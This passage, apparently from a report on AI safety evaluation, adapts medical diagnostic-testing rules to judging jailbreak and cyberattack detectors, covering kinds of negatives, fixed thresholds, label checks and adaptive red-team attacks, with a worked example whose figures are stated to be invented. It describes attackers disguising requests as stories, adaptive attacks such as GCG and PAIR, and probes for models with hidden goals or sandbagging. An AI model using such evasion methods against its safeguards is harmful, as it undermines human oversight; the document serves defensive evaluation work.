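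*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, makes a similar distinction between evidence that a score separates closely related things and evidence that it supports claims about real use. Many test sets provide poor evidence of either kind. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that their makers often took tasks from existing sources without checking that the tasks represented what the benchmark was meant to measure, and a set chosen for convenience may be neither realistic nor deliberately hard.

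Most of a security team's requests would be hard negatives in Google's tests, so easy negatives would be unrealistic for that team and the wrong basis for a claim about usability.

An evaluator doesn't need test cases in the proportions found in real use to claim that a detector recognises the property itself. The test in which two models gave the same denial is valuable even though few users will question a model with a hidden goal. Label quality matters much more here, because a few labelling errors can hide the difference between a good detector and a mediocre one.

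Security differs from both because an attacker can choose to use the rare kind of attack. Suppose 98% of past attacks were plain requests and 2% were disguised as stories. At those frequencies, Google's selected probe would miss about 9% of attacks. Once attackers learned that stories work better and switched to them, the same probe would miss 42%. Google's formula avoids part of this problem by weighting each kind of attack equally, but an equal average still understates how often the probe misses the most effective kind.

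An attacker can also exploit harmless text. They might hide alarming phrases in a shared document so that a filter blocks a colleague's work, or overwhelm reviewers with harmless messages that trigger alarms. To claim that a filter resists this abuse, an evaluator would need to test it on adversarial negatives, even if such examples are rare in current traffic.

Weak attacks are still useful in security testing because a system that fails against them is clearly insecure. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) set a minimum standard based on widely available jailbreaks and deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target. They state that meeting the standard doesn't guarantee security, but failing it shows that a system lacks the best defences now in use. Two of the four leading models they tested in July 2026 failed, and the two that passed should next be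 tested against stronger attacks.

To compare the security of several systems, evaluators need to attack each one afresh, because a fixed test set built from one system's failures would favour its competitors. Bowman and Dahl suggest occasional competitions that measure how hard it is to find valid failures for each system, alongside frequent tests on a conventional benchmark.

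## How should negatives and attacks be chosen and reported?

Medical researchers had to answer this question first, because a diagnostic test is only useful if it can tell ill people from others with similar symptoms. Most of their rules also suit AI safety detectors, but the rules for testing against an opponent who adapts come from computer security.

### Plainly ill patients and healthy volunteers

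In 1978 David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein observed that studies can misrepresent how a test will perform in practice if they include too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Many researchers call this "spectrum bias". *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* uses "spectrum effect" instead, because a test's accuracy really differs between groups of people.

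For example, in one series an early blood test for bowel cancer was positive for only one of 43 healthy people, but for a third of people with diverticulitis and 70% of people with one type of bowel inflammation. The groups were small, but people with bowel complaints are the ones a doctor would want to test.

In 1999, Jeroen Lijmer and colleagues measured the size of the problem using 218 evaluations of medical tests. They compared *diagnostic odds ratios*, the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. Studies that compared ill people with a separate control group reported ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of ordinary patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). A test that correctly classifies 80% of each group has a ratio of 16 (odds of 4 to 1 divided by odds of 1 to 4). Tripling that gives 48, the ratio for a test that correctly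 classifies about 87% of each group.

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the analysis on 487 other studies. Only five compared severe cases with healthy people. Their ratios were 4.9 times as high, with an interval from 0.6 to 37.3. The exaggeration was severe for a test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol. Other studies with separate control groups had ratios only 1.1 times as high (0.4 to 3.4). This suggests that the exaggeration comes from choosing extreme cases rather than from recruiting the two groups separately, though the intervals are too wide to be sure.

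Accuracy was lower than usual in studies of patients whom doctors had referred for the test, with a ratio half as high (0.3 to 0.9). Rutjes and colleagues suggest that patients who obviously have the disease and those who probably don't may not get the test, which would leave the hard cases.

Easy negatives don't always distort the results. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a 2026 review, left out four studies whose control groups included people not suspected of having the disease. The results barely changed, though only five studies remained. The test looks for the bacterium's DNA, which other back problems don't produce, so healthy controls may be nearly as informative as ill ones. But another 2026 review, *Liquid Biopsy and Nonendoscopic Biomarkers for Precision Early Detection of Esophageal Cancer*, treats the contrast between advanced cases and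 healthy controls as a central reason why promising results for early cancer tests based on blood markers fail in practice.

### Medical reporting rules

STARD, first published in 2003, lists what every study of a diagnostic test should report. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) updated it as *STARD 2015*, which has 30 items. Researchers should report how they chose the threshold and whether they fixed it in advance, how severe the disease was in participants who had it, and what other conditions the remaining participants had. They should also give the number of participants with each combination of test result and diagnosis, with confidence intervals for the accuracy figures. In a safety evaluation, the severity of disease corresponds to how obvious the attacks are, and the other conditions correspond to the mix of negatives.

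The *QUADAS-2 Evaluation Form*, which reviewers use to assess other researchers' studies, includes questions on whether a study avoided using separate groups of ill people and controls, and whether it set its threshold beforehand. Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues published a successor, *QUADAS-3*, in February 2026. Reviewers now begin by describing the ideal trial, and they judge each estimate separately instead of giving the whole study one verdict. Separate judgments would suit safety papers, which often contain a sound false positive rate and a much weaker claim about attacks.

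A version of STARD for AI-based medical tests followed in 2025. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, it puts extra emphasis on where the data came from, how people labelled them, and tests on outside data.

Researchers may not follow a checklist just because it has been published. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evidence that studies reported only 1.4 more items on average after the first STARD checklist appeared. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 studies from a radiology journal and found that fewer than 20% explained their sample size or gave the full table of counts. Safety researchers would probably do no better unless journals, buyers or regulators required these details.

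### A standard for safety evaluations

The table below adapts these rules to safety evaluations. "New" marks a proposal that goes beyond the cited work.

| Step | Origin |
|---|---|
| State the claim and the closest alternative explanations | Intended use and hypotheses from Bossuyt and colleagues; listing alternatives is new |
| Test one fixed detector on five kinds of negative | Each kind comes from earlier studies; requiring all five is new |
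| Report each kind before any average | Medical advice on subgroups; Google's cyberattack study did this |
| Set the threshold on one source and test on others | Fixed thresholds from QUADAS-2, held-out sources from Fomin; the combination is new |
| Report the best blind baseline beside the score | Chen |
| Compare lies with honest answers from the same model | Lin's study of sandbagging detectors |
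| Check hard labels without seeing the detector's verdicts | Medical rules; applying them to hard negatives is new |
| Give recall at a stated false positive rate, with counts and intervals | Bossuyt and colleagues, Beyer and colleagues and research on membership tests |
| Attack defences adaptively and report success by effort | Nasr and colleagues and earlier work on image classifiers |

Evaluators should choose negatives that distinguish their claim from other explanations of the detector's results. For example, a detector that is claimed to recognise requests for help with a cyberattack might instead be reacting to security vocabulary, to long messages, or to the style of the dataset the attacks came from. Each of these would cause different mistakes. A detector that reacts to vocabulary would flag a question about a famous breach, one that reacts to length would flag a large but ordinary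 coding request, and one that reacts to style would flag harmless prompts from the same dataset. If evaluators can't think of a negative that would distinguish the claim from one of the alternatives, they should narrow the claim.

### The ladder of negatives

The five kinds of negative form a rough ladder:

| Rung | Example for a cyberattack detector | Meaning of a high false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
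| Random | A cake recipe | The filter will disrupt almost everybody |
| Same subject | A question about how a past breach happened | The detector reacts to the topic |
| Minimally changed pair | "Find a way into the server I run", paired with "the server my old employer runs" | The detector misses the distinction in the claim |
| Adversarial | A harmless request that somebody reworded until the detector flagged it | An opponent can trigger false alarms on purpose |
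| Sampled from use | Last month's harmless requests to the product | The filter will disrupt this product's users |

The last rung is often easier than the others, but any claim that the filter will rarely get in users' way depends on it.

Minimally changed pairs usually take the most work. In Jayabahu's game about a secret flag, some pairs of conversations are identical except that the speaker is an "ally" in one and a "rival" in the other. In one version, the model answers with a letter that stands for 0 or 1, and the code changes in every trial so that the letter can't become a shortcut. Safety prompts need the same care. If every harmless version contains the words "I run", a detector can learn those words, so the evaluator should express ownership in many ways and include attackers who lie about it.

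The detector should stay the same on every rung. Jayabahu tried 14 versions of the instructions given to Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained separately for each version read the flag's true value in conversations with rivals with AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained once on another version, scored at least 0.875 on all 14. On the version that produced the 0.080, both probes were perfect in conversations with allies. An evaluator who retrains the detector for each rung therefore can't tell whether a change in the score comes from the negatives or from the retraining.

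An evaluator should report each rung before giving an average, and should state the weights with it. An average can hide the size of a problem, as Fomin's results show. Across all the datasets, holding out the test source lowered the probe's AUROC by about 8 points, but the easiest harmless collections contributed almost nothing to the drop because the probe did well on them either way. On five datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts, accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 points.

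### Thresholds, baselines and labels

An evaluator should choose the threshold on one source of data, record it, and then test on sources that were not used for training or for choosing the threshold. A dataset's official test split is not enough. Six of Fomin's datasets have official test splits, which come from the same sources as the training data, and the probe's AUROC on them was 0.997, as high as in ordinary cross-validation.

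The false positive rate will usually drift from its target on new sources. The evaluator should report this drift instead of adjusting the threshold to remove it, because an operator will encounter drift too.

Under Chen's proposed rule, a score counts as evidence about an explanation only if it beats all blind baselines on the same test cases and falls to their level or below when the evaluator substitutes another feature's explanation. A similar rule would work for detectors. The evaluator could compare a probe with baselines based on word counts, length and source, then retrain it with shuffled labels to check that the high score disappears. This report proposes the second check, which is weaker than Chen's because a probe that relies on a shortcut would also pass. Chen also registered most of the analyses in advance and marked those chosen after seeing the data, which any evaluator could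 do with almost no extra work.

Checking labels can introduce bias. Developers tend to recheck the negatives that their detector flagged, because each one might be a labelling error. Suppose a test has 100 positives, of which the detector catches 80, and 500 hard negatives, of which 20 are really attacks. The detector flags 12 of those 20. If the developers recheck only the negatives it flagged, they will move these 12 to the positives, and recall will rise from 80% to 82% (92 of 112). If they recheck all 500, they will also find the eight attacks that the detector missed, and recall will fall to 77% (92 of 120).

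In medicine, Lijmer and colleagues found that studies reported diagnostic odds ratios 2.2 times as high (interval 1.5 to 3.3) when they confirmed positive and negative results by different methods. Rutjes and colleagues later estimated a ratio of 1.6, with an interval that includes no effect. People who check labels in a safety test should therefore see a random selection of flagged and unflagged cases, without knowing which are which. The report should give results with and without the cases on which the checkers disagree.

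Finally, readers need to know how many prompts each rate is based on. Beyer and colleagues calculate that a success rate of 50% on 150 prompts has a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 58%, and public sets of harmful requests typically have only 100 to 500 prompts. Researchers often use fewer, sometimes only 40, without documenting how they chose them. To measure a false positive rate of about 5% on a given rung to within two percentage points, an evaluator needs roughly 460 negatives on that rung.

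### A checklist for attack tests

In 2019 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences for image classifiers. It advised researchers to state what the attacker knows and can do, to design attacks for the particular defence, and to plot the attack's success rate against the amount of distortion allowed. The plot also exposes broken attacks, since an attack that can change a picture without limit and still fails must be faulty.

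Text has no equally natural measure of distortion, so the number of attempts or the amount of computation has to replace it. The following checklist takes its main requirements from Nasr and colleagues and adds some from other work:

- **Access.** State whether the attacker sees only the final output, also sees scores such as a filter's confidence, or can inspect the model's internals. Nasr's team define these three levels.
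- **Adaptation.** Include at least one attack aimed at the way this defence works, and let the attacker revise it after each failure.
- **Comparison.** Run the same attack with the same budget on the system without the defence.
- **Effort.** Report the share of targets broken after 1, 10, 100 and more attempts, and note whether the share was still rising at the end. Making this compulsory is new.
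- **Informed outsiders.** Give human testers the details of the defence and an easy way to query it. Nasr and colleagues want AI companies to do this at scale, and advise academics to spend time attacking their own defence by hand and to release the code.
- **Verification.** Read the apparent successes, because an attack can fool the automated judge instead of the model.
- **Settings.** Publish the exact prompt format, system prompt and numerical precision.
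- **Usefulness.** Report false alarms and completed tasks at the same settings as the attack results.

An attack's settings can affect its success rate as much as the defence does. Beyer and colleagues ran the attack program GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable configurations. Its success rate was 47% without a system prompt and 71% to 85% with one, depending on details such as the prompt template and the precision of the model's weights. A developer who compared a new defence with a published figure could mistake the effect of different settings for an improvement.

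A defence that passes every item may still be insecure. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They also warn developers against tuning a defence to stop particular automated attacks, since it may remain vulnerable to others.

### A worked example

Suppose a company builds a detector for cyberattack requests to its coding assistant. It sets the detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary requests from one source, then tests the detector on other sources without changing the threshold. The company uses the same ordinary requests to set the threshold for the blind baseline, which counts words. All the figures are invented.

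| Test cases | Flagged by detector | Rate (95% interval) | Flagged by word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random harmless requests | 40 of 5,000 | 0.8% (0.6–1.1%) | 0.9% |
| Harmless security questions | 42 of 600 | 7% (5–9%) | 31% |
| Harmless halves of pairs | 58 of 200 | 29% (23–36%) | 61% |
| Harmless requests, reworded up to 50 times each | 71 of 100 | 71% (61–79%) | Not tested |
| Harmless requests sampled from use | 26 of 2,000 | 1.3% (0.9–1.9%) | 2.4% |
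| Plain attacks from a new source | 352 of 400 | 88% (84–91%) | 79% |
| Harmful halves of pairs | 168 of 200 | 84% (78–88%) | 63% |

The company wrote 215 pairs, but the table leaves out 15 of them, where its reviewers disagreed about the harmless half. The detector's false positive rate on all 215 would be 27% if it flagged none of those 15 and 34% if it flagged all of them.

Word counts catch 79% of the plain attacks, so the detector's 88% is weak evidence that it recognises anything more than vocabulary. The pairs are much better evidence, because word counts flag nearly the same share of harmful and harmless halves, while the detector flags 84% of the harmful halves and 29% of the harmless ones. The detector must be using information that word counts miss, although it still makes many mistakes.

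The average false positive rate over all 7,900 negatives is 3.0%, which isn't close to the rate on any rung.

The company also has outside testers attack the assistant. They know how the detector works and pursue 100 forbidden goals. An attempt succeeds if it gets past the detector and the assistant gives a usable answer.

| Attempts per goal | Goals achieved without the detector | Goals achieved with it |
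|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 6% |
| 10 | 88% | 29% |
| 100 | 99% | 69% |
| 500 | 100% | 84% |

The company may claim: "At a threshold fixed in advance, the detector flagged 1.3% of harmless requests sampled from our assistant and caught 88% of plain attack requests from a new source. Informed attackers achieved 69% of their goals within 100 attempts." Anyone selling the detector to security teams should add that it flagged 29% of harmless requests closely matched to attacks.

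The company should not claim that "the detector identifies cyberattack requests with 98% accuracy." The detector did classify 5,312 of the 5,400 random requests and plain attacks correctly, which is 98%. But a classifier based on word counts would also score 98% after rounding, and the claim implies that the figure applies to disguised attacks and to harmless requests that resemble attacks.

The attack results support the claim that the detector slows attackers down. Attackers achieved half their goals on the first attempt without the detector, but needed between 10 and 100 attempts with it. The results don't show what share of attacks the detector will stop in the long run, because the success rate was still rising after 500 attempts.

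### Cost, secrecy and reuse

Word counts, held-out sources, separate results for each rung and confidence intervals take little time and need only data that evaluators already have, so evaluators with small budgets should still include them. Harmless prompts also take little compute to run. Beyer and colleagues point out that a test for over-refusal takes one response per prompt, whereas PAIR, one of the more efficient automated attacks, can take 60 responses each from the target, the attacking model and the judge. A team that lacks the resources to run strong attacks can still publish a good study of false positives, provided it makes no claim about security.

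Expert-written pairs and human attackers are the main expenses. It makes sense to spend money on the evidence a claim requires, so a company that promises only that interruptions will be rare should pay for a larger sample of real use instead. A team that can afford to attack only some targets should choose them by a published rule. Beyer and colleagues note that an undocumented selection saves one team money but forces every later team to rerun the older methods for a fair comparison.

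A public test set can become less useful because developers can train on it, deliberately or not, but outsiders can't find the mistakes in a secret one. Researchers found the faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read them. One compromise, proposed here, is to write all the cases together, divide them at random, publish half and let an outside body check and run the rest. If a detector does much better on the public half, the likely cause is that its developers trained or tuned it on those cases. The case for partial secrecy doesn't extend to the defence itself, because outside testers need to know its design to try the attacks most likely to work against it.

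Even a secret test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a detector on the same 100 positives, and every version has a true recall of 80%. The best version will score about 87% by luck, and the company will probably choose it. The company should make this choice on a separate development set and use the final test once, or at least report how many versions it tried. Adversarial negatives become unreliable even faster. Evaluators have to rebuild them for every new detector, with the same search budget each time if anyone wants to compare the scores.
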